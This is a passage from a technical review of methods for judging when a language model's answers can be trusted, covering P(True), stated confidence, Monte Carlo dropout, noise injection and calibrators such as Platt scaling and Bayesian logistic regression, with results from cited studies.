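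Summed likelihood comes from the same pass as averaged likelihood, so it needs no extra computation. When P(True) is compared with summed rather than averaged likelihood, its gain for Qwen-7B on ARC shrinks from 0.33 to 0.13, and it does worse for all five models on TruthfulQA. The practical results are also closer. If at most 10% of the ARC answers Qwen-7B releases may be wrong, it can answer 46% of the questions with P(True) and 33% with summed likelihood. At a limit of 20%, it can answer 67% and 68%. On TruthfulQA at the 20% limit, it can answer less than 1% with P(True) and 35% with summed likelihood.

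The comparison with summed likelihood is not exact, because each score was tested on the answers from its own selection rule, and summing can select a different option. Some of summed likelihood's advantage in coverage may come from choosing better answers. The gains on ARC may also overstate how much P(True) helps when a model judges answers it wrote itself. Averaging is a poor way to choose an option, so some of the errors probably came from the selection rule rather than from what the model had learned, and a model can easily reject an answer that it would never have written.

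### The effect of model size

Seifi and colleagues did test written answers, using twelve open multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Of the three leading methods, only P(True) improved clearly with model size. Its average AUROC was 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion. Kernel language entropy, a refinement of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of fixed groups, stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. Token entropy stayed at 0.67 or 0.68.

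Size alone does not make a model good at checking its own answers. Phalod's two largest models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the DeepSeek model was much worse at self-verification than the Qwen model. Extending the trend to the strongest commercial models would be guesswork, because several of them no longer return the probabilities that P(True) needs.

The best method also depended on the answer's length. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over all twelve models, and the number of times it runs the model per question.

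| Method | Runs | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Highest token entropy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Seifi and colleagues suggest that P(True) does best on single sentences because there is only one fact to judge. A long answer contains many claims, and a single verdict cannot show which of them is doubtful. Even so, in the models with at least 26 billion parameters, P(True) reached 0.76 on long answers, against 0.72 for kernel language entropy. Sampling is less informative on multiple-choice questions, where ten samples often agree completely. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, the ten samples fell into only 1.4 groups on average.

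These results led the team to combine methods. Their system uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. It also runs the question through the model once more with "UNKNOWN" as an allowed reply, and flags the answer if the model gives that reply. The combination raised the average AUROC to 0.79 with three runs, from 0.74 for the best single method with eleven.

### Stated confidence in current models

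*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities. Four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a separate step, each model saw its answer and rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the temperature-scaled probability of the chosen option. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, with 0.546 for the ratings and 0.746 for the probability. Recalibrating the phrases on other marked questions reduced their calibration error to 0.032 or less but could not improve their AUROC.

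Elicited scores do not always rank answers worse than token probabilities do. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared the two on 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in an image-based task. The AUROC was 0.648 for the belief elicited from the model and 0.644 for the raw token probability, which is no real difference. Without recalibration, the elicited belief was far better calibrated. It averaged 0.55, close to the model's accuracy of 0.53, while the raw probability averaged 0.97.

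Stated confidence also does better against the answer token's probability in models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence ranked answers better in four of seven comparisons. This fits the earlier point that written reasoning can leave the final token nearly certain.

The quality of stated confidence varies widely among stronger commercial models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an accuracy of 76.0%, a Brier score of 0.103 and an ECE of 0.069. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more accurate, at 82.7%, with the same Brier score and an ECE of 0.086. These figures allow only an indirect check on separation. If Claude had given every answer a confidence of 0.76, its Brier score would have been 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.182. Its actual score of 0.103 is possible only if right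 answers had higher confidence on average than wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, had a Brier score of 0.367, much worse than the 0.247 it would have got by always stating its accuracy as its confidence.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.786 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano, with each model tested on only 108 diagnostic cases. The accuracies imply that the first three models made between four and six errors each, so their order could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 performed too well for its AUROC to be estimated.

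### Whether models act on their own confidence

A model might contain useful information about its own reliability without using it to decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by repeating their questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o then abstained on 56.6% of them, mostly where its earlier token probability had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Abstaining on more than half the questions raised accuracy on those it answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

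To test whether confidence affects abstention, the team took the average difference in Gemma 3 27B's internal activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted it while the model was answering. The abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. The evidence is weaker than this range suggests because the team defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining, so the added activations already included a tendency towards or away from abstaining.

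Models follow an explicit confidence threshold only loosely. When Kumaran and colleagues told four models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but they were too cautious. A model with 80% confidence that followed the instruction exactly would answer at any threshold below 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. Gemma almost never abstained at most thresholds until the team reworded the instruction.

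Kumaran's later study suggests that stated confidence reflects whether a model would choose to give an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence, with no mention of a next step. They were then given their answers again and chose whether to show them to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Token probabilities did not show this difference. In the four models that did not reason first, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. A gate based on stated confidence may therefore largely reproduce the model's own decision about whether to abstain, including its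 mistakes.

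## The view that the model should be perturbed: Monte Carlo dropout

Token probabilities, self-verification and stated confidence normally come from one fixed set of weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Supporters of the Bayesian approach object that training data never determine the weights completely. Many other settings would fit the data about as well but may produce different answers to a question unlike anything in the data. Monte Carlo dropout is meant to reveal these differences, which a single setting cannot show, by comparing repeated runs with random units switched off.

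### What one set of weights leaves out

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned against reading the softmax output as the model's confidence, because a model can be uncertain even when that output is high. They illustrated this with a two-class classifier trained on a narrow range of inputs. Outside that range, the fitted curve continues in the same direction and softmax converts its height to a probability of 1, even though other curves that fit the training data would go in other directions.

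Suppose three settings of the weights fit the data equally well. On a new question with two possible answers, the first answer's logit exceeds the second's by 10, 2 and −3 under the three settings. Softmax turns these leads into probabilities of 0.99995, 0.88 and 0.05 for the first answer. A model with the first setting would assign that answer a probability near 1, but the average over all three settings is 0.64. Averaging the leads before applying softmax would hide most of the disagreement, since the mean lead of 3 gives a probability of 0.95.

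Bayesian inference makes this averaging systematic. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The data then raise the probability of weight settings that fit them and lower the probability of the rest, producing the posterior. To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability. The settings should agree where the data were plentiful and may disagree where they were scarce, so their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it.

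### From dropout to an approximate posterior

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. During training, software sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, such as 0.1, using a new random pattern (a mask) for each example. The network therefore can't depend too heavily on any one unit. After training, the software normally turns dropout off and rescales the weights to compensate for the extra active units.

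Gal and Ghahramani connected this to variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In their family, random columns of each weight matrix are zero. Zeroing a column has the same effect as dropping the unit that feeds it. Drawing weights from this distribution is therefore identical to performing dropout, as *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) points out. If q is the simpler distribution, the best member of the family minimises

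−E_q[log p(data | weights)] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is large when networks drawn from q fit the data badly. Estimating it with one random mask per training example gives the usual dropout training loss. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from the prior. It reduces approximately to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. By this argument, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted an approximate posterior, and can use it without retraining.

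Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, runs the network T times on the same question with a new mask each time, and averages the T sets of softmax probabilities. The variation among these sets provides information that a single run lacks.

Gal and Ghahramani tested this on small networks. They trained one on about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used it to extrapolate to a distant point. With dropout off, it confidently predicted an absurd value. Turning dropout on left the average prediction wrong, but the predictions varied much more between passes. In another test, they rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in 12 steps and ran a digit classifier 100 times on each image. The classifier labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For images near the middle of the rotation, the probability of the top digit could vary from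 nearly 0 to nearly 1 between passes. Gal and Ghahramani argued that the classifier should refer such images to a person for labelling.

### Three scores from the same passes

The passes supply several possible scores for a gate. The simplest is the mean probability of the chosen answer, which takes the place of the ordinary softmax probability. The variance of that probability measures how much the passes disagree. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) measures disagreement over all the options together:

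BALD = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

The entropy of the average prediction measures the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual passes measures the uncertainty that remains once a dropout mask has fixed the weights. Subtracting this from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which weights to use.

The table shows three questions with two options and four passes each. Entropies are in nats.

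| Predictions in the four passes | Mean | Variance | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) every time | 0.60 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) twice, (0.25, 0.75) twice | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| (0.98, 0.02) every time | 0.98 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first two questions have the same averaged prediction, so a gate that uses the mean probability can't distinguish them, but BALD can. In the first, every version of the network gives nearly even odds, as it should for an ambiguous question. In the second, the versions give conflicting predictions, and more training data might resolve the conflict.

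BALD alone is a poor gate for the same reason. A high value indicates doubt, so the gate would release answers with low values, including the near toss-up in the first row. It would also release the answer in the third row, even if that answer is wrong. The network may have learned a falsehood so firmly that every pass produces it, whichever random units are removed. The variance is then 0 and the mean probability is 0.98, so none of the three scores would block the wrong answer.

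For written answers, the software can generate a new answer on each pass, but the texts may diverge within the first few words, so it has to compare whole answers instead of probabilities. Alternatively, it can keep one answer fixed and recalculate its token probabilities under each mask. Either way, the mask should stay the same from the first token to the last, because each mask represents one setting of the weights.

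### Whether dropout gives a real posterior

A real posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that duplicating the data doesn't narrow the dropout distribution. Training minimises the average loss per example plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every example a hundred times leaves the average unchanged, so the best solution is the same and the dropout passes vary as much as before. Bayesian inference would treat the copies as a hundred times as much evidence. Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", but they use it to show that the dropout rate doesn't depend on the data, which is a real defect.

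The lemma keeps the weight penalty fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation divides it by the number of examples. This difference only partly answers the objection. As Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already acknowledged in *Concrete Dropout*, a network with a fixed dropout rate can become more certain only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. They therefore learn the rate during training. A larger network pushes the rate towards 0.5, and more data pushes it towards 0. In a test on artificial data, the rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The disagreement between passes also shrank.

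Osband and colleagues replied that this improves the approximation in the long run but doesn't guarantee how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact inference. It also loses part of the original appeal, because a network already trained at a fixed rate would need further training.

A separate problem is that the KL divergence between dropout's distribution over weights and a continuous prior is undefined. Dropout gives all its probability to a finite set of weight settings, one for each mask, and a continuous prior gives any such set a probability of zero. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) raised this objection in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. Gal and Ghahramani had proposed blurring each weight setting with a little noise, and Gal later proposed dividing the weights into a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both remedies lead to the same well-defined objective, and that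 dropout training follows its gradients. They left open whether minimising this objective gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, concluded that the result is "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function. Ten weights allow 2¹⁰ masks, and none of the 1,024 resulting models matched the true one, which therefore had a probability of zero. The positions of these models also depend on which weights the masks remove, and have little to do with what the data leave uncertain. This second problem is more serious for a gate. Any finite collection of models, including an ensemble of separately trained networks, will almost certainly miss the exact truth, but its members may still disagree in useful places. If the masks determine where the models disagree, the disagreement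 may appear in the wrong places.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) gave an example of this in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. If the training data form two clusters, uncertainty should rise in the gap between them, and it did with methods close to exact inference. They proved that dropout can't produce this rise in a network with one hidden layer of standard (ReLU) units if no inputs are dropped. The variance of the output is then a sum of convex functions of the input, so between two points it can't exceed the larger of its values at those points, and passes that agree at both clusters must also agree in the gap.

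The theorem doesn't apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, dropout can match any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as desired. But training has to find suitable weights, and in their experiments deeper networks often remained overconfident in the gap. Their tests used small regression problems, so they don't show how large language models behave on questions that fall between familiar topics.

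A gate needs only a score that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so it can work without a true posterior. But a sound posterior would have given a reason to trust the score before testing it. Without one, the case for Monte Carlo dropout depends on experiments. Holm and colleagues, for example, tested it on text classifiers and found that it gave only slightly better uncertainty estimates than plain softmax.

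### Language models without dropout

Many large language models, including Meta's LLaMA family, have no dropout layers. Developers can add dropout when they run such a model, but Gal and Ghahramani's argument does not apply, because it requires the network to have been trained with random dropout masks. Each mask added afterwards produces a network that was never fitted to data.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) measured how dropout affects accuracy in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*. They dropped 1% of the outputs of the upper feed-forward layers while a model answered multiple-choice questions from CSQA, a test of common sense. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.5%, or by about 32 of the 1,221 questions. Adding small random numbers to the same kind of output instead gave 70.8%, which is no real change from 70.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that added noise disturbs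 information without deleting it. They did not report an AUROC for dropout, so their experiment does not show whether disagreement between dropout runs would have identified errors.

Their own method adds noise to the feed-forward activations in roughly the top third of the layers. For each answer, the software draws one list of random numbers between 0 and a small maximum and adds it in each of these layers for every token, so each answer comes from one slightly altered model. The model writes ten answers this way, still sampling words at random as usual, and the score is the entropy of the ten final answers.

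On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, noise raised the AUROC of Llama 2 7B from 0.716 to 0.761, while its accuracy barely changed, from 23.6% to 24.1%. The model wrote ten answers both with and without noise, so the comparison is fair in terms of compute. The table gives the AUROC without and with noise for all six models. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions with short written answers.

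| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

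The average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K, 0.020 on CSQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise helps more when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the effects of the noise build up over many steps. If so, noise would help least with short factual answers.

Liu and colleagues tested whether adding noise helps more than just raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Without noise, AUROC on GSM8K stopped improving between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, but adding noise at 0.8 improved it further. The entropy from noise alone and the entropy from temperature alone correlated at only 0.58, so the two kinds of randomness partly flag different questions.

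On TriviaQA, the choice of score mattered more than the noise. Without noise, predictive entropy, which uses the token probabilities of the sampled answers and corrects for length, had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.757 for semantic entropy. Adding noise raised these to 0.799 and 0.772. A developer who can read token probabilities might gain more by changing the score than by perturbing the model.

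The method needs no training, but it does need marked answers to set the amount of noise. Liu and colleagues chose the amount separately for each model and set of questions, and the best maximum noise level ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. When they used a single setting for Llama 3.2 3B, scaled to the size of its activations, its AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.827 to 0.799. The Bayesian interpretation is also looser than for dropout because the spread of the noise is not fitted to the training data, so the method is closer to a test of how easily the answer changes.

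### Accuracy under dropout in small models

Older and smaller transformers do have dropout layers. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 of them, from the BERT, GPT-2 and related families, to label statements true or false. The largest had about 355 million parameters. They ran each model 100 times per item with a dropout rate of 10%, and 10 of the 19 were less accurate than with dropout off. The worst case was a version of RoBERTa already specialised in reading comprehension, which fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. They concluded that Monte Carlo dropout often does more harm than good.

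The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The abstract mentions 1,000 test samples, but 800 were used for training and only 200 for testing, with a single random seed. With 200 items, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If dropout made no difference on average, about half the models would still score lower by chance, which is close to the 10 of 19 that did.

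Accuracy fell by an average of about 1.4 points across the 19 models, which also suggests a small effect. The five largest falls add up to almost 60 points, so the other 14 models must have gained more than 2 points each on average. There is no obvious reason why deleting random units would make single passes more accurate, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. ALBERT, which had the second-largest fall, gave different results from run to run even with the dropout rates set to zero, so some source of randomness was still active.

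Caiado and Hahsler also reported that dropout harms memory much more than reasoning. Accuracy on the memory items fell from 80.4% without dropout to 53.3% at a dropout rate of 60%, while accuracy on the reasoning items hardly changed. But the models were already guessing on the reasoning items without dropout, getting only 50.8% right, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

They also did not measure whether the passes disagreed more on wrong answers, although the method's main purpose is to estimate confidence. They scored each of the 100 passes separately and averaged the accuracies, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities and then picks one answer, which usually cancels some of the errors in single passes. The study gives good reason to check accuracy before using dropout in a specialised model, but little evidence about whether dropout works as a confidence score.

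### Dropout confined to adapters

Fine-tuning can bring dropout back into large models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices, called adapters, and many implementations apply dropout to these. Doyle (2025), in *BayesLoRA*, proposed leaving this dropout on after training. Because it doesn't affect the original weights, repeated passes over the same input differ only in the adapters' contribution.

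Doyle tried this on DistilBERT, a small text classifier, using a tenth of a standard set of film reviews and 20 passes per sentence. These are the results for five example sentences.

| Sentence | Variance | Mean probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a film | 0.00000 | 0.979 |
| Criticism of a confusing plot | 0.00000 | 0.031 |
| "I've seen better films" | 0.00038 | 0.839 |
| Good news about a company's profits | 0.00124 | 0.215 |
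| Nonsense made up largely of invented words | 0.00032 | 0.231 |

Doyle takes the larger variances in the last three rows as a sign that the method works, but a variance of 0.00038 is a standard deviation of only 0.02. The classifier rated the third sentence, a complaint, as positive with a probability of 0.84, give or take 0.02. The nonsense sentence had an even smaller variance, so a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag nearly everything else with any variance at all.

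On held-out reviews, errors became more common as the variance rose, with a rank correlation of 0.376. The plain probability might explain much of this correlation. Softmax with two options is most sensitive to changes in the logits when the probability is near 0.5, so borderline predictions vary more between passes even if the logits vary equally for all reviews. Doyle did not compare the variance with the plain probability.

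Doyle shows that the method also misses some unfamiliar inputs. An adapter of rank r responds to at most r independent directions in its input. For a layer with 768 inputs and an adapter of rank 64, an input can therefore change in at least 704 independent directions without affecting the adapter's output. An unfamiliar input that differs only in those directions adds no variance. Any overconfidence in the frozen weights also remains, because dropout isn't applied to them.

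### Passes and access to the weights

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of passes. Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that the passes can run at the same time, so the user need not wait longer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that this isn't always possible when computing resources are limited. Running the passes together also doesn't reduce the total computation. Systems can save some computation by perturbing only the later layers, because the earlier layers then need to process the question only once.

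A few dropout passes may be enough. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw their graphs but found ten reasonable for an estimate. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) used dropout passes to reduce the attention that BERT-sized classifiers give to unstable words. Calibration improved little beyond five passes, and the calibration error varied by less than 0.007 across settings with three, five or ten. Temperature scaling, which needs only one pass, gave better calibration on familiar data than ordinary Monte Carlo dropout.

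However, calibration error is an average over thousands of questions, while a gate accepts or rejects each answer individually. In the second row of the BALD example, the probability has a standard deviation of 0.35 between passes. The standard error of its mean is 0.16 with five passes, 0.08 with 20 and 0.035 with 100. With five passes, chance could easily determine whether such an answer passes a threshold of 0.7. BALD also tends to be too low when there are few passes, and with a single pass it is always 0.

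Every version of the method needs control over the network's internal activations, which ordinary commercial interfaces do not provide. Developers therefore need the model's weights and software that can alter the computation as it runs. Users of a closed model can still sample several answers, but this varies only the choice of words, not the weights.

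## The view that trust must be learned from marked answers: calibrators

The case for Monte Carlo dropout came to depend on experiments, and testing a confidence score requires answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Supporters of calibrators start from those marked answers. A score of 0.9 means little until someone counts how many answers with that score were right. If 70% were right, the gate should treat 0.9 as 0.7. A calibrator is a small model, fitted on marked answers, that makes this kind of correction.

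The other approaches also depend on marked answers to some extent. Plaut and colleagues used 20 marked questions to set a threshold on token probabilities, and the noise experiments needed marks to choose the amount of noise. Without marks, Phalod could not have discovered that TinyLlama's self-verification on TruthfulQA was worse than chance.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, give another reason to expect poor confidence scores from a model that has not been trained on marked answers. Language models learn to imitate human writing, and most people judge their own reliability badly on unfamiliar subjects, so a model that imitated them perfectly would do the same.

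One objection to calibrators is that marking answers takes work, especially for open questions, where someone has to decide whether a differently worded answer is right. Kapoor and colleagues used a stronger language model to mark answers, after checking its marks against those of human graders. A calibrator is also trained on one model's answers to one kind of question, and it may need new marked answers when either changes.

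### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The simplest calibrators leave the language model alone and adjust only its score. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

q = highest value of softmax(z₁/T, z₂/T, …).

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. The most probable option stays the same, so the model's answers don't change. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the correct options the highest total log probability on questions held back from training. This requires marks that identify the correct option even when the model chose another. A developer who knows only whether each answer was right can fit T to the top option's probability instead.

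Platt scaling is logistic regression with one input:

q = σ(a·s + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The input s is usually the log-odds of the original confidence, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. Fitting a and b requires only answers marked right or wrong. With b = 0 and a = 1/T, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling for a choice between two options.

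Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Among all functions f that never fall, it picks the one that minimises

(f(c₁) − y₁)² + (f(c₂) − y₂)² + …,

where c is an answer's confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The result is a staircase. To build it, software sorts the marked answers by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scoring group is more accurate. Each final group gets its own accuracy as its probability. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the method as binning in which the data determine the edges of the bins. It also needs only marks of right and wrong.

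The ten answers from the first section show how the methods differ. Temperature scaling, applied to the log-odds of each confidence, fits them best with T = 2.6, and Platt scaling fits them best with a = 0.82 and b = −1.10.

| Original confidence | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
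| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Both answers at the bottom of the original list were wrong. Temperature scaling can't correct for this, because 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and 0 divided by T is still 0. Platt scaling lowers 0.50 to 0.25. Isotonic regression fits the marks most closely, but with so few marks it overfits. It gives the top two answers a probability of 1 and the bottom two a probability of 0, each based on only two marks.

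Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the least flexible method, usually worked best on classifiers from 2017. For a network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, it cut the calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.050. Matrix scaling, which fits a weight for every pair of classes, had to fit 10,100 numbers from 5,000 marked images for this network, and it raised the error to 0.255. Temperature scaling did less well on text. For newsgroup posts, it reduced the error from 0.080 to 0.041, while fixed bins reduced it to 0.036.

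Recent work on language models tends to favour Platt scaling. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), whose method adjusts how confidently a model words its answers, found Platt scaling consistently better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression and fixed bins. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found Platt scaling competitive throughout and temperature scaling generally ineffective.

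The kind of score probably explains the change. Guo and colleagues adjusted a full set of class probabilities, whereas the code study used scores such as the lowest token probability in an answer. A long correct program may contain one token with a probability of 0.3. If 70% of such programs are correct, the score should rise from 0.3 to 0.7. Temperature scaling of a single probability can't move it past 0.5, but Platt scaling can because it includes the shift b.

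Simple calibrators can work with few marked answers. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both generally reduced calibration error on problems from the same set, and isotonic regression was often effective with only 50 marked answers. However, if a model is right 80% of the time, its accuracy measured on 50 answers has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. A correction based on so few answers helps when the original scores are off by much more than that.

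### What recalibration does to the order of answers

Recalibration keeps answers in the same order if a higher old score always gives a higher new score, as with the halved confidences in the first section. Platt scaling keeps the order whenever its slope is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to stated confidence for 22 combinations of model and task. The slope was positive every time, so recalibration never changed the order.

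A negative slope reverses the order, which helps if the original order was backwards. For TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, reversal would turn an AUROC of 0.363 into 0.637. Isotonic regression can't do this because it never lets the probability fall as the score rises. On a small sample, though, a negative slope may be due to chance, so a developer should check it on fresh answers before reversing a score.

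Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it can create ties. In the example of ten answers, the six with confidences from 0.70 to 0.95 all end up at 0.67. A gate can then release only two, eight or all ten answers. AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.83 because ties count half and several of the tied pairs were in the wrong order. This gain comes from testing the map on the answers used to fit it. On new answers, ties may just as well erase correct orderings.

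Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence when questions have more than two options, because it acts on all the logits. Suppose the top option on one question has a probability of 0.88 and a single serious rival, 2 logits below it. On another question, the top option has a probability of 0.91 and three rivals, each 3.4 logits below it. At a temperature of 2, the gaps shrink to 1 and 1.7 logits, and the probabilities fall to 0.73 and 0.65. The first answer now ranks higher because raising the temperature increases the combined share of several weak rivals more than the share of one strong rival.

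Whether this reordering helps depends on the questions, and T is fitted for calibration, not ranking. To rank answers substantially better, a calibrator usually needs information beyond the original confidence score.

### Bayesian logistic regression

Platt scaling extends easily to several inputs, or features. For each answer, these might include the log-odds of the top probability, the highest token entropy, P(True), the length of the answer and the topic of the question. If x is the list of features, starting with a constant 1, and w is the list of weights, then

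probability of being right = σ(w·x) = σ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

Ordinary logistic regression makes predictions from the single best set of weights, without accounting for uncertainty about them. Bayesian logistic regression averages its predictions over a posterior distribution of weights, as Bayesian treatments of a whole network do. The regression has perhaps five or ten weights rather than billions, so the calculation takes little computing power and doesn't need dropout.

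The prior usually gives each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V. If pᵢ is the predicted probability for marked answer i, the logarithm of the posterior is

Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] − (w₀² + w₁² + …)/(2V) + constant.

The first part is higher when the predictions match the marks, and the second is lower when the weights are large. The function has a single peak, ŵ, which standard software finds quickly.

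The exact posterior has no simple formula, so a common method, the Laplace approximation, replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Its covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the weights are, is

S = [I/V + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ]⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Every marked answer adds a term inside the brackets and so narrows the distribution. An answer with a predicted probability of 0.5 has a factor of 0.25 in its term, whereas one at 0.99 has a factor of only about 0.01. Unlike the dropout distribution in Osband and colleagues' lemma, this one narrows as evidence accumulates.

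For a new answer with features x, the score w·x then has mean m = ŵ·x and variance v = xᵀSx. Averaging σ over this range of scores gives approximately

σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

This approximation comes from *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, in which MacKay argued that a classifier's output should be an average over the posterior. He called the effect "moderation" because uncertainty about the weights pulls the probability towards 0.5.

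Suppose two answers both have a mean score of 2. Ordinary logistic regression gives each a probability of 0.88. The first resembles many marked answers and has a variance of 0.2, which lowers its probability to 0.87. The second is unlike them and has a variance of 4, which lowers its probability to 0.78. A gate with a threshold of 0.80 therefore releases only the first, whereas it would release both if it used ordinary logistic regression.

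A variance of 4 could arise on a topic that the marked answers don't cover, if the calibrator has a separate weight for each topic, with a prior variance of 4, and the marked answers have already determined the other weights. The table shows what happens as people mark answers on the new topic, assuming that each answer has a predicted probability of 0.88 and that the mean score stays at 2.

| Marked answers on the topic | Variance of the score | Averaged probability |
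|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 45 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

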